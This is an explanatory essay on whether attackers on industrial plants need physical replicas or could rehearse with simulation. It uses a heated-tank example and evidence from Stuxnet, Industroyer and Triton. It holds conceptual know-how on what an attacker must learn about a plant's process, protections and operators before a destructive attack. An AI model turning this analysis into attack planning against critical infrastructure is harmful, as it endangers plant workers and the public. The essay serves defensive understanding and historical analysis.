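# Do attackers on industrial plants need physical replicas, and could simulation replace them?

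## Industrial control systems and what a rehearsal is meant to establish

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and networks that runs the physical processes in a facility such as a power station or waterworks. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or move physical equipment. An OT failure can flood a building or black out a city, whereas a failure in office IT usually loses data or working time. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site and showed that an attacker can cause an OT failure through software.

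Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. That kind of rehearsal needs a physical replica, which is real equipment of the target's type used to try out an attack. Replicas require money, space and purchased parts. A process simulation needs no such equipment, because it is software that calculates how a plant's temperatures, flows, pressures or voltages change over time. Whether a simulation could replace a replica depends on what the rehearsal is meant to establish, which is hard to understand without knowing roughly how a plant works.

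### A heated tank

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of industrial control systems as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator changes the process accordingly.

A food factory might keep 1,000 litres of water at 60 °C in a steel tank. The tank's sensors are a thermometer and a level gauge. Its actuators are a 20-kilowatt electric heater and a valve that lets in cold water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the temperature with the 60 °C that an engineer has entered as the set point, and switches the heater on or off. An operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), displays the temperature and level and lets staff change the set point. A database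 called the historian records readings, commands and operator changes.

Two further layers protect the process if the loop goes wrong. The first is the safety system, separate equipment that shuts the process down when it enters a dangerous state. In this example, it is a second thermometer with its own controller, which cuts power to the heater at 85 °C. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the rest of the plant, although NIST notes that some modern ones exchange data with the main controls. The last layer works without a computer: a relief valve opens if pressure builds up, a dial on the tank shows the true temperature whatever the screen displays, and a worker can close the inlet by hand. NIST says such mechanisms limit the effects of a digital incident, though the manual ones may require someone to travel to the site.

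The tank's temperature follows from an energy balance. If *m* is the mass of water, *c* its specific heat, *P* the heater's power and *k* a number for how readily the tank loses heat to the room, then

$$m\,c\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - k\,(T - T_{room})$$

Without heat losses, the full tank would warm by about 0.29 °C a minute, so a heater stuck on would take roughly two hours to bring the water from 60 °C to 95 °C, or one hour with the tank half full. This calculation is a very simple process simulation. The equation is in any textbook, but the value of *k*, the real output of an ageing heater and the usual water level are specific to the tank. The equation also leaves out the condition of the relief valve and the worker who may walk past the dial during those two hours.

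### Getting in, and then doing something

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on a plant into two stages. The first looks like ordinary espionage. Intruders enter the company's office network, secure a way back in, steal documents and passwords, and look for a path to the plant's own network. Office computers and suppliers often already hold a good deal of information about the process. Intruders can skip much of this stage if the plant has connected its controllers directly to the internet.

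In the second stage, the attackers develop, test and use something that will affect this plant in the way they want. This is a different kind of difficulty, because engineers arrange each control system around its own process, whereas a program that encrypts office files works much the same in any company. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, point out that one company making the same product in two factories may run very different control systems in each. An attacker with full control of the tank's PLC can turn the heater on, but whether that trips a cut-out, burns out the heater or only warms the water slightly depends on facts that have little to do with computing.

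Assante and Lee expected attackers to do their development work on stolen data, since only "brazen" ones would experiment on a running plant. To get a reliable effect, they wrote, the attacker *must* test on "similar or identically configured systems", and for larger effects this may mean acquiring physical equipment. This is the judgement of two experienced practitioners, illustrated with two case studies and based more on engineering sense than on a count of attacks. NSA and CISA, the US agencies for signals intelligence and for infrastructure security, made a weaker claim in their advisory *Control System Defense: Know the Opponent* (2022), which says an attacker *may* procure similar systems and set them up as a mock-up for practice. They added that states can easily obtain most control equipment and that groups with limited means can often find it through willing vendors and secondhand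 resellers. One large question about real attacks is therefore whether testing on similar systems is necessary or only an option.

### Process comprehension

The second stage requires process comprehension, which means knowing a particular plant well enough to predict the physical effects of changing its controls. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) coined the term in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* and tried to spell out what it consists of.

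The researchers worked on a testbed, a laboratory installation with real or simulated industrial equipment. Theirs moved water between two tanks. It had a PLC with a local operator screen, a second controller that reported to a remote monitoring station, and a historian, all commercial products of the kind utilities buy. Their goal was to overfill one tank without the people watching noticing anything wrong, and they asked what they would need to know to do it.

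Information about how a plant works comes from six kinds of source. The PLC's program shows how the process should run and which safeguards the controller enforces. The operator screen's configuration shows what staff can see and override. The historian's settings show which readings matter to the people who run the business, and recorded network traffic shows what normal operation looks like. Piping diagrams include mechanical parts that often do not appear in any program, such as the testbed's check valves, which physically prevented water from flowing in certain directions. The sixth kind includes operating procedures, inspection routines and component limits, such as how long a pump can run dry before it is damaged.

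None of these was enough alone. A PLC program is fairly readable with the engineers' comments in it, but without comments or descriptive names it is extremely hard to interpret until it is matched against something else. Working out which software label stood for which physical valve or pump was among the most time-consuming parts of the job. The rig also had an extra level sensor wired to the second controller, so an attacker who falsified the reading on the local screen would have left a true one elsewhere. Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker without such detailed knowledge would probably cause only obvious, quickly noticed disruption, and that the work would have to start again at each facility, even if two water works had similar designs.

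The researchers knew their own testbed, so they could list what an outsider would need but not estimate how long an outsider would take to get it. They also worked on the target itself, so they had no separate rehearsal to compare with it. Their two-tank testbed is far simpler than a refinery, so the list is better read as a minimum.

Some of this work may be automatable. *PCaaD* (2021) also observes that no single resource gives an attacker enough understanding, and takes a first step towards extracting part of that understanding automatically. Attackers have meanwhile been doing the work already. In *Launched* (2026), which announced its yearly report, the industrial security company Dragos described groups that had gone beyond holding access to plants and were mapping control loops. Help Net Security's article on the same report, *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial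 threat actors*, adds that these groups collected configuration and alarm files, and infers that attackers "no longer need to guess how a process behaves".

That inference goes too far. Files taken from the heated tank would show the set point and the temperature that triggers the alarm, but not how fast the tank loses heat or whether the relief valve has rusted shut.

### Five questions

Cary and Cebul reduce a destructive attack to two tasks, manipulating the process and keeping the defenders from responding in time. For anyone preparing such an attack, those tasks break down into five things to find out beforehand:

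1. Does the tool run on the device without crashing it?
2. Does the process respond as expected?
3. Does the equipment suffer damage?
4. Do the protections fail to stop it?
5. Do the operators fail to notice?

Later sections judge each replica or model by these five.

Crashes are a worry because industrial devices are fragile. Assante and Lee warn that merely scanning a plant network for devices can make communication cards fail. Cary and Cebul write that a version of Havex, malware that gathers information about industrial networks, was reportedly discovered in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. To test whether a tool is stable, attackers need the right model of device running the right version of its software, but they don't need to reproduce the plant's water, heat or pressure.

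How the process responds depends on physics and the particulars of the plant, as with the tank and its unknown *k*. Unlike the single tank, a real plant has interacting control loops. These loops exist to cancel disturbances, so a change in one place may trigger corrections in several others, and a neighbouring controller that the attacker has never examined may undo the whole effect.

Damage is harder to predict than temperature. A plant spends nearly all its time inside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it normally runs, so its records hold little data on conditions outside it, where equipment mostly breaks. Manufacturers publish limits, like the dry-running times that Green and colleagues mention for pumps. But a published limit marks the point where the maker stops guaranteeing a part, and the part may not fail until well past that point.

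The sources differ in emphasis on protections. Cary and Cebul stress that a cyber attack cannot reach mechanical devices with no network connection, such as a pipeline's pressure release valve, and that these devices limit the destruction. NSA and CISA warn that an attacker may settle for the lesser harm that the protections allow, and that in some scenarios manipulating several parts of a system at once may be more than physical safety systems can handle. Both views can be true because each protection guards against a particular hazard. The tank's relief valve prevents a burst but does not protect the heater if the water boils away. A rehearsal therefore has to include the specific safeguard against the harm the attacker intends.

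Of all the parts of a plant, the operators are the hardest to learn about from equipment. NSA and CISA note that intruders can set monitors to show normal conditions and can suspend alarms. Green and colleagues argue, by contrast, that physical changes can't be erased like a log file, since people hear a pump straining or find a wet floor. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reported an industrial survey by the SANS training institute in which incidents had risen 1.7 times and detection had slowed. But spotting an intruder on a network is a different skill from noticing that a tank is too hot, and an attacker would care about both.

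Not every attacker needs the answer to all five questions to be yes. An attacker who only wants to stop production may not care whether anything breaks, and may be pleased if the operators notice.

### A device, a unit, a plant

People use the word "replica" for things of very different sizes. A replica of a device is one PLC or one safety controller on a bench. A replica of a process unit is a working copy of a part of the plant that does a physical job, such as a tank with its heater, valves and controller. A replica of a whole plant reproduces the units, their connections and the control room, which for a refinery would mean building a second one.

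Researchers who build testbeds face the same choice. *ICS-CTM2* (2022), a scheme for grading testbeds, requires even a basic one to have four components: a physical process, field devices, a communication architecture and a control centre. A bench with one PLC has only one of the four. The scheme ranks all-physical testbeds highest for fidelity but describes them as usually expensive and slow to develop. Fidelity is how closely a replica or simulation matches the real plant in the respects that matter for a given question. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) finds that virtual testbeds are cheap but that physical processes are not easy to simulate with high fidelity. Many laboratories compromise by building hybrid testbeds, which connect real controllers to a simulated process. An attacker could do the same, rehearsing with physical equipment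 for some of the five questions and with simulation for the rest.

The table sets out what each size of physical replica can establish, by the reasoning above.

| | Device | Process unit | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool runs without a crash | Yes, if model and software version match | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Process responds as expected | No, there is no process | Yes within the unit, but not upstream or downstream | Largely |
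| Equipment suffers damage | Only the device itself | Yes, at the price of the copy | Yes, at the price of the copy |
| Protections fail | Only the logic inside a safety controller | Those that the builder included | Most, if the copy has the target's settings and wear |
| Operators fail to notice | What a screen would display | The same, plus noise, heat and leaks | Only with a crew that works as the target's does |

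Even the entries in the right-hand column are conditional, because a copy is new and the target has been in use. Over time, scale builds up in pipes, technicians bypass a sensor and forget to record it, and somebody replaces a valve with a different make. An attacker can reproduce these details only with information about the target, which buying more hardware does not provide.

### Attackers who guess

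Some attackers proceed without fully understanding their target. Cary and Cebul contrast two approaches. The first is to learn the target almost completely, perhaps build a model of it, and program each step in advance. They give Stuxnet as the example and call this the hardest and surest way to prepare. The second is to write malware that fills gaps in the attacker's knowledge by searching and guessing once it is inside. Their example is CRASHOVERRIDE, also known as Industroyer, which briefly cut power in Kyiv in 2016. Two of its modules relied on information from an attack on Ukraine the year before. Two others found the names of devices on the network by trial and error, but the attackers had to place these modules on the right parts of the network themselves.

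The contrast is weaker than it looks, because CRASHOVERRIDE used a good deal of collected intelligence. The guessing it did was also fairly easy, since a program can try device names one after another until a device responds. The physical effect needed no guess, because opening a circuit breaker interrupts the current in any substation. Trial and error works less well for causing damage or defeating protection. The operation's attempt to disrupt the grid's protection features failed, and the blackout left no lasting damage. Cary and Cebul suggest that, because plants vary so much, attacks meant to work at more than one site may be limited to disruption.

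In 2020 they also expected machine learning to help mainly the first kind of attacker, by turning a plant's stored data into a model for rehearsal, and they thought only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit. By August 2026, US agencies were warning of hackers who used AI against industrial controllers (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). But help with reaching a controller is relevant at most to the crash question. An attacker who wants to break a particular machine still has to learn the rest elsewhere.

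## Reports that Stuxnet was tested on real centrifuges

The Natanz plant that Stuxnet attacked used thousands of centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors separate the isotopes in uranium hexafluoride gas. Iran's model, the IR-1, is based on a Dutch design that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole in the 1970s. Khan later sold the machine, known as the P-1, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, its P-1s went to the United States.

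Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, in which gas flowed through 15 stages. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) used a study of the code, along with photographs and video of the plant, to distinguish two attacks. The 2007 version of Stuxnet interfered with valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The version that spread in 2009 and 2010 changed the speed of the rotors. Both attacks strained the rotors, but a test of one would provide little evidence about the other.

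### What journalists reported

*Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), a New York Times article, reported that Israel had spun centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's at Dimona, the centre of its unacknowledged nuclear weapons programme. It said that Stuxnet had been tested there over the previous two years, and that the worm appeared to have wiped out about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. The article cited unnamed intelligence and military experts familiar with the site.

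The most specific statement came from one of these, an American expert on nuclear intelligence, who said that Israel had used P-1 machines and that the worm worked because "the Israelis tried it out". Avner Cohen, who has written a book on the Israeli bomb programme, said on the record that centrifuges had long been important at Dimona and that, according to his sources, Israel had mastered the technology with great difficulty. He had "no specific knowledge" about Israel and Stuxnet. The article did not establish how Israel got its P-1s, and said only that an American test plant "may" have played a role.

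*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes the American testing, based on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the programme. They said the United States built copies of the P-1 centrifuge and borrowed some of Libya's from storage at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee for "destructive testing". The work was split among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not guess its purpose. Sanger called this a "virtual replica of Natanz", which in context seems to mean real machines at several sites rather than a computer simulation. After several false starts, the worm made centrifuges destroy themselves by abruptly changing their speed. Late in George W. Bush's presidency, the rubble of one destroyed centrifuge lay on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

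Kim Zetter, who spent two years researching the book *Countdown to Zero Day*, gave a different account of how the work began when interviewed by Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries. According to Zetter, scientists at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee laboratory, first studied Libya's centrifuges to estimate how soon Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and the idea of sabotage came later. On work at Dimona, Zetter referred only to "reports". Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) later wrote in Yahoo News that the United States had flown Libyan components to Oak Ridge and to a facility in Israel by March 2004. They said that a sabotage test on centrifuges took place in 2006, and that Bush authorised the operation after seeing that it could succeed.

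That article's main news was that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer. The engineer entered Natanz several times in 2007 and brought out details of its configuration, which the attackers used to update their code. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch role. In January 2024, however, Modderkolk reported in the newspaper de Volkskrant that the agent was a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* summarises that investigation, which also produced a disputed estimate of Stuxnet's cost. One source said the malware had arrived on a water pump, but Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry Stuxnet.

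This 2024 material does not concern centrifuge tests, but it is a reason to treat the other accounts with caution, because reporters with several intelligence sources apparently got the agent's nationality wrong in either 2019 or 2024.

### Fewer sources than stories

There are fewer independent sources than articles. Sanger co-wrote the 2011 report and wrote the 2012 one. *Israel tested worm linked to Iran's atomic woes* (2011), a Reuters story in the Mail & Guardian, only relayed the earlier report. Zetter and Modderkolk had their own sources for the Dutch agent, but they give no source for their statement about the 2006 test.

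*New Info on Stuxnet* (Mikko, 2011), a post for the security company F-Secure published two days after the 2011 article, overstated the claim. It summarised the article as saying that Israel had built a replica of the Natanz facility, but Broad and colleagues had written only that Israel had similar centrifuges. The post did note that the newspaper offered "no direct proof" of joint American and Israeli development.

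| Claim | Support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The United States held P-1s from Libya | Several accounts; UN inspectors had catalogued Libya's equipment | Strong |
| The United States and Israel made Stuxnet | Unnamed officials, in two newspapers | Fairly strong |
| American laboratories broke centrifuges with it | Sanger's unnamed participants; Zetter and Modderkolk, without a stated source | Moderate |
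| Israel tested it at Dimona | Unnamed experts in one article, one of them in any detail | Weak |
| Testers used a complete cascade filled with gas | Langner's inference | No witness |

The report by The Washington Post, the second newspaper in the table, supports the claim about who made Stuxnet but not the one about how they tested it. The report appears in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012).

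The dates conflict as well. Sanger puts the rubble near the end of Bush's term, around 2008, whereas Zetter and Modderkolk put the test that persuaded Bush in 2006. The Dimona tests reportedly took place "over the past two years", which would mean 2009 and 2010. Yet Zetter and Modderkolk report that the attackers compiled the attack code for both versions, the last step before release, on 24 September 2007. If all these dates are right, the Dimona tests came too late to shape that code and could at most have served to check it before the later releases.

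Broad and colleagues also suggested in the 2011 article that a study of Siemens controllers at the Idaho National Laboratory had given the United States a chance to find the weaknesses that Stuxnet used. But the article dates the study to early 2008, several months after the attackers had compiled the code. Zetter (2011) called the article "sparse on detail".

Of the three dates, 2006 best fits a rehearsal before first use. But in Sanger's account the worm broke centrifuges by changing their speed, while the first version to reach Natanz used pressure instead. In the podcast, a build-up of gas breaks the centrifuge whose remains are taken to Bush, though that part comes from Rhysider's narration, not Zetter's testimony. Later accounts may have merged several tests into one.

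### What the code implies

The code is better evidence in one respect, because anyone with a copy can examine it. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) noted that the security company Symantec had verified many of the group's findings on the more complex attack. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* described a working copy of the earlier version and confirmed that it acted on valves.

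Both teams found that Stuxnet was written for one specific plant. Langner wrote that its treatment of valves and sensors showed "deep physical and functional knowledge" of the target. That is good evidence that the attackers understood the process, but they could have learned about it without a replica. The information may have come from the Dutch agent, or from the reconnaissance program that, according to Sanger, mapped the plant's controllers for months before work on the worm began.

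The case for a rehearsal is more indirect. Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, assumed there was a test laboratory because an organisation going to so much trouble would surely test its product. He wrote this three months before anyone reported such a laboratory at Dimona. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* described the code as mostly bug-free, which is rare in malware. The full *Stuxnet Dossier* concluded that the attackers would have needed a "mirrored environment" of controllers, modules and peripherals. This evidence suggests that they tested the code on control equipment, but not necessarily on centrifuges.

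Langner went further, arguing that the weapon was too complex to have any hope of working without thorough testing. He said the testers *must* have had a fully functional IR-1 cascade running on real uranium hexafluoride, because changes of pressure or speed have completely different effects on empty centrifuges. His point about the gas is strong, since the load on a rotor's wall depends on the pressure inside as well as the speed. It shows that empty centrifuges would have misled the testers, but it leaves open whether a good calculation of the gas flow could have replaced a full cascade.

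The witnesses also don't describe what Langner inferred. Sanger's sources spoke of small-scale tests spread over several sites. Zetter mentioned cascades at Oak Ridge when discussing how the centrifuges were studied, but did not say that Stuxnet was run on a complete cascade. Langner wrote after both New York Times articles, so they can't be treated as later confirmation of his conclusion.

### Which of the five questions needed centrifuges

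Testing whether the tool would crash required only the right controllers. Langner's company, which had five employees, ran the worm on a rack of Siemens controllers in Hamburg.

How the process would respond was harder to establish, because the centrifuges in a stage share pipes, so when a valve isolates one, pressure rises in the others. Iran's rotors failed so often that its engineers relied on a protection system with two layers, one that cut off failing machines and another that vented the excess gas. Langner thinks the venting arrangement was probably Iran's own, and speculates that its fine control dates from between 2003 and 2006. If so, nobody could have learned about it from Libya's equipment. Anyone building a replica would have needed information from inside Natanz to know what to build.

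Given that information, a real cascade with gas in it would have shown the interactions directly. A process simulation might also have shown them if its makers had good measurements of how the gas, valves and rotors behaved. A few real centrifuges could have supplied some of those measurements, and so aided simulation rather than replaced it.

Simulation seems least able to replace real machines for predicting damage. The share of rotors that survive a given strain probably depends on small flaws in each one, so an attacker can't work it out just from knowing that rotors are fragile, which Langner says was common knowledge and took little research. The attackers also seem to have wanted subtle damage. In Langner's reading, they meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives while leaving Iranian engineers to suspect their own workmanship.

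That aim is difficult to rehearse even with the right equipment. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in December 2010, cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a cascade of 164 centrifuges would have about 1.4 failures a month. An attack that doubled the rate would add another 1.4, too few for testers to distinguish from chance after a month on one cascade. The rubble in the Situation Room showed that the worm could break a centrifuge, which is easier to test.

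The P-1s were also imperfect substitutes for Iran's centrifuges. Oak Ridge sent some to Britain for general testing. One expert told Broad and colleagues that they "failed hopelessly" there because they were too crude to spin properly. Iran made its own centrifuges in large numbers, so a Libyan machine had the same design but not necessarily the same manufacturing faults.

Testing the protections would have required a mixture of equipment. Testers could have tried the controller's part in the protections on a bench with artificial sensor signals. But the Institute pointed out that the plant's control system might have softened the change of speed, and that the attack might have ended before the rotors reached the target speed. One centrifuge with its motor and power supply would have been enough to settle whether the rotors reached that speed in time.

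The earlier version of Stuxnet recorded normal readings and replayed them to the control room to deceive the operators. Testers could check this with controllers and display software. But Langner thought that staff in the cascade hall would have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Testers could not discover that problem with controllers alone, and they would find it in a simulation only if somebody had thought to include noise.

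### Did the rehearsal make the difference?

No government has confirmed the tests or published records of them. This is only weak evidence that they did not happen, since governments would keep a secret programme quiet anyway. But without records, outsiders cannot check how many machines the testers used, how often they failed, or what they changed as a result.

The American expert's claim that the tests made the worm effective also depends on the worm having been effective. International inspectors found in late 2009 that Iran had taken 984 centrifuges out of service, but Sanger dates a loss of nearly 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges to the summer of 2010. The Institute considered Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the removals it had studied, but listed several things it did not know and noted that production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010.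 Langner accepted that the 2009 problems could in theory have had a completely different cause.

Langner thought Stuxnet was designed to do limited damage, so the low damage need not mean that the preparation was poor. Iran kept a stock of spare centrifuges equal to at least half the number it was running, and he argued that destroying every working machine at once would have delayed the programme by no more than the two years he credited to Stuxnet.

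Still, the attackers changed their method in 2009, and one possible reason Langner considered is that the pressure attack had achieved nothing. They kept learning at Natanz, whatever they had already learned from replicas. Sanger's sources described the worm as ready to "test against the real target". The first attacks were small, and President Obama later received updates and authorised each next step. This is evidence against the idea that a replica had answered every question in advance.

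The replicas also had a political use. Bush was sceptical, and according to Zetter and Modderkolk he approved the operation only after seeing the result of a test. Sanger reports that American officials closely involved Israel in the work to convince it that sabotage was succeeding and to dissuade it from striking Iran's nuclear facilities. A broken centrifuge is more persuasive to a president than a graph from a simulation. The tests may therefore have been essential for getting approval but only helpful for writing the code, and an attacker who needs nobody's approval could skip the tests meant to win it.

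## What malware and investigations show about the attackers' test equipment

Most of the evidence that Stuxnet's makers rehearsed came from unnamed officials, but the evidence on two later attacks is mostly technical. The malware Industroyer caused the Kyiv blackout of December 2016, and Triton, also known as Trisis, shut down part of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Analysts took both pieces of malware apart, and investigators examined both victims' networks. None of them reported seeing the attackers' test laboratory, so they inferred what equipment the attackers probably had from what the code could do and where it went wrong.

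### How analysts infer testing from code

Suppose an intruder at the food factory with the heated tank leaves behind a program that can rewrite the PLC's instructions. Engineering software exchanges messages with a PLC according to a protocol, a set of rules that some manufacturers never publish. If this manufacturer kept its protocol secret, the intruder most likely learned it from a copy of the software or a PLC of the same type. If the program works only with the software version on this PLC, the intruder probably also knew something about this factory. A complicated program that works on the first attempt has probably run somewhere before. If it contains a mistake that a single trial would have exposed, probably nobody tested that part in its final form.

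Any of these inferences can be wrong. Someone writing malware that uses a published protocol may need only the documentation and free software that imitates a device. Intruders can also borrow a controller or experiment on the victim's.

Malware also contains far more evidence of controllers than of pumps or boilers, because it sends its messages to controllers. Attackers might spend a year heating a replica of the target's tank and put only one number from that work into the program. An analyst could not tell whether the number came from an experiment, a textbook or a stolen document.

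### Industroyer and the Kyiv substation

The 2016 blackout in Kyiv lasted about an hour and cut off roughly 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's consumption, according to lecture notes from LMU (2026). In *Win32/Industroyer*, a white paper for the security company ESET, Cherepanov (2017) judged it "very unlikely" that anyone could have written and tested the Industroyer malware without access to the specialised equipment used at the target.

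Cherepanov didn't argue for this separately, but the rest of the paper suggests the reasons. The malware could use four protocols found in electrical substations. It searched for names typical of control software from the Swiss company ABB and erased files that ABB products use. It came with a tool aimed at one family of Siemens protective relays, which detect dangerous currents and make circuit breakers disconnect a line.

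This is good evidence that the malware's developers had expertise, but weaker evidence that they had equipment. The four protocols are published standards, and Cherepanov also suspected that the developers had based one module on a free software project. They could have written much of the malware from documents and tested it on software that imitated a substation device. Cherepanov's judgement is plausible, but it comes from an experienced analyst's sense of how people write such code.

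*Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018), a paper by a researcher at Dragos, reconstructs the operation from logs and files recovered from the victim. The attackers were in the company's office network by October 2016 at the latest, and possibly from January. Their first recorded activity in the control network was on 1 December, 16 days before the blackout on 17 December. That is very little time to write and debug modules for four protocols, so they probably did most of that work earlier, away from the target's control equipment.

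The logs have gaps, however. On 12 December the attackers tried one password on more than 100 machines whose names they already knew, and Slowik concluded that they had done considerable reconnaissance beforehand. In *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (2021), McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero of the US research organisation MITRE point out that some modules also needed the addresses of particular devices and control points. The three found no public reporting on how the attackers obtained these addresses. This is hard to reconcile with Cary and Cebul's statement that two modules relied on information from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and where the addresses came from seems to be an open question.

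The way the attackers were organised is another reason to suspect they had a laboratory. McFail and colleagues noticed that the intruders' behaviour changed once they reached the control network, and inferred that a specialised team with tools for the electricity sector had taken over. Dragos has since described two groups that divide the work, one gaining access and the other carrying out the industrial attack. A permanent, specialised team would have good reason to keep its own equipment, although this evidence too is circumstantial.

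### The relay tool that reached no relays

The tool aimed at the Siemens relays failed because a programming error kept all its messages from reaching the devices, and the attackers had no way to correct this during the operation. Slowik called the tool "effectively useless". Cherepanov had described it a year earlier without mentioning the fault, so even a careful reader of the code can miss an error that stops it from working.

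Testing the tool on one relay would probably have exposed the error within minutes. The attackers may never have run the finished tool against a real relay, or they may have tested an earlier version and introduced the error afterward. Attackers who have equipment don't necessarily test everything on it, so Cherepanov may have been right that these attackers had substation equipment, even though they evidently did not test this tool properly.

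The tool relied on a flaw that Siemens had fixed in 2015, so even if its messages had arrived, they would have disabled only relays that nobody had updated. Testing on a purchased relay could not have shown how many of the target's relays still had the flaw.

Slowik's account of the tool's purpose changed. The 2018 paper described it as a way to hinder the operators' control of the substation. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that by 2019 Slowik suspected the attackers wanted the relays out of action when the power came back, so that a surge might damage equipment and prolong the outage, perhaps for months. The code had not changed between the two analyses. An analyst can tell from the code what a tool would do to a relay, but has to guess what the attackers hoped would happen to the grid.

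If the 2019 reading is correct, the attackers wanted a physical effect that they could not have tested on a bench of relays. To find out whether anything would break, they would have needed real high-voltage equipment or a good simulation of that part of the grid. Slowik thought it was unclear whether the attack would have caused damage even if the tool had worked, because transmission networks have many other safeguards. No published evidence indicates that the attackers had investigated those safeguards on a replica or in a model.

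According to SecurityWeek, the attackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but compromised fewer than they intended. A replica with three or four devices can't reveal this problem, which arises from the number of machines and the differences among them.

Part of the malware was set to act on 20 December, three days after the blackout. Slowik found that the attackers had built this part before the blackout, so it was a planned second round rather than a fix based on the results of the first. That makes it less likely that they were using the Kyiv substation to test and improve their malware.

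The parts that did work operated circuit breakers, whose physical effect needed little rehearsal. In 2017 Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* warned that the framework could be used against other countries' grids. But it treated an extension to other industries as hypothetical, because the attackers had shown no knowledge of other physical processes and new protocols alone would not be enough. The next known version, Industroyer2, also targeted electricity systems. Dragos records that the same group deployed it in 2022 to try to disrupt power at a Ukrainian substation.

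### Triton and the two shutdowns

On a Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controller was a Triconex, made by the French company Schneider Electric. E&E News reported in 2019 that Schneider's specialists took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, though engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators found the Triton malware, which had compromised at least six controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

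The attackers apparently wanted neither the shutdown nor the attention. In December 2017 the security company FireEye, which had investigated the intrusion, assessed "with moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant by accident. Security Affairs' *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator* quotes the assessment.

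Triton communicated with the controller through a protocol that Schneider had not published. FireEye first theorized that the attackers had learned the protocol by buying a controller and its engineering software. Steve Miller, a FireEye researcher, later found parts of the malware that came from the legitimate software, as well as typing errors and signs that the attackers only partly understood what they had copied. Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack* reports these findings and says that Reid Wightman of Dragos thought the attackers had probably needed the hardware to create and test Triton. Wightman doubted that they had obtained ready-made code from a supplier, because the malware handled only the few parts of the protocol that the attack required.

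This is strong evidence that the attackers had the software. The evidence that they had the hardware is less direct, because it depends on the judgement that nobody could have got so far without a controller to test on. That judgement is reasonable, and other researchers later reached it from experience.

To build a useful replica of a device, an attacker needs a small amount of precise information about the target. E&E News reported that Triton fitted the exact controller model and version of its built-in software installed at Petro Rabigh. The attackers could not have learned which version the plant was running by buying a controller on the open market. They must have learned it from the plant or from someone who knew it, as Stuxnet's makers must have done with the venting arrangement at Natanz.

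### The Moscow institute

In October 2018 FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (CNIIHM), a state institute in Moscow. According to E&E News, the main grounds were that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton, and that a nickname buried in one of the group's tools also appeared on a Russian social media site. The institute had departments with experience in critical infrastructure and military technology, and FireEye thought it probably had the people and knowledge to help develop the malware.

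FireEye said it was highly confident of the link but was less certain who wrote Triton. It had no specific evidence either way on whether CNIIHM built the tool, and it inferred that the institute was capable of doing so partly from the institute's description of its own work. It also could not rule out that one or more employees had acted without approval, though it found this less plausible. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute over Triton in October 2020, and the Justice Department unsealed charges against an institute employee in March 2022.

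A state research institute could easily afford a safety controller and might also have laboratories for other industrial equipment, so a larger replica is conceivable. However, FireEye's published evidence concerned people and computers, not test rigs.

### What went wrong on 4 August

A Triconex controller has three processors that check one another. Soon after the attackers installed Triton, one processor raised an alarm and the controller began a safety shutdown, as its designers intended. *TRITON* (Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano, 2018), a study by the security company Nozomi Networks, could not establish whether the fault was caused by the installation or by something the attackers ran afterwards.

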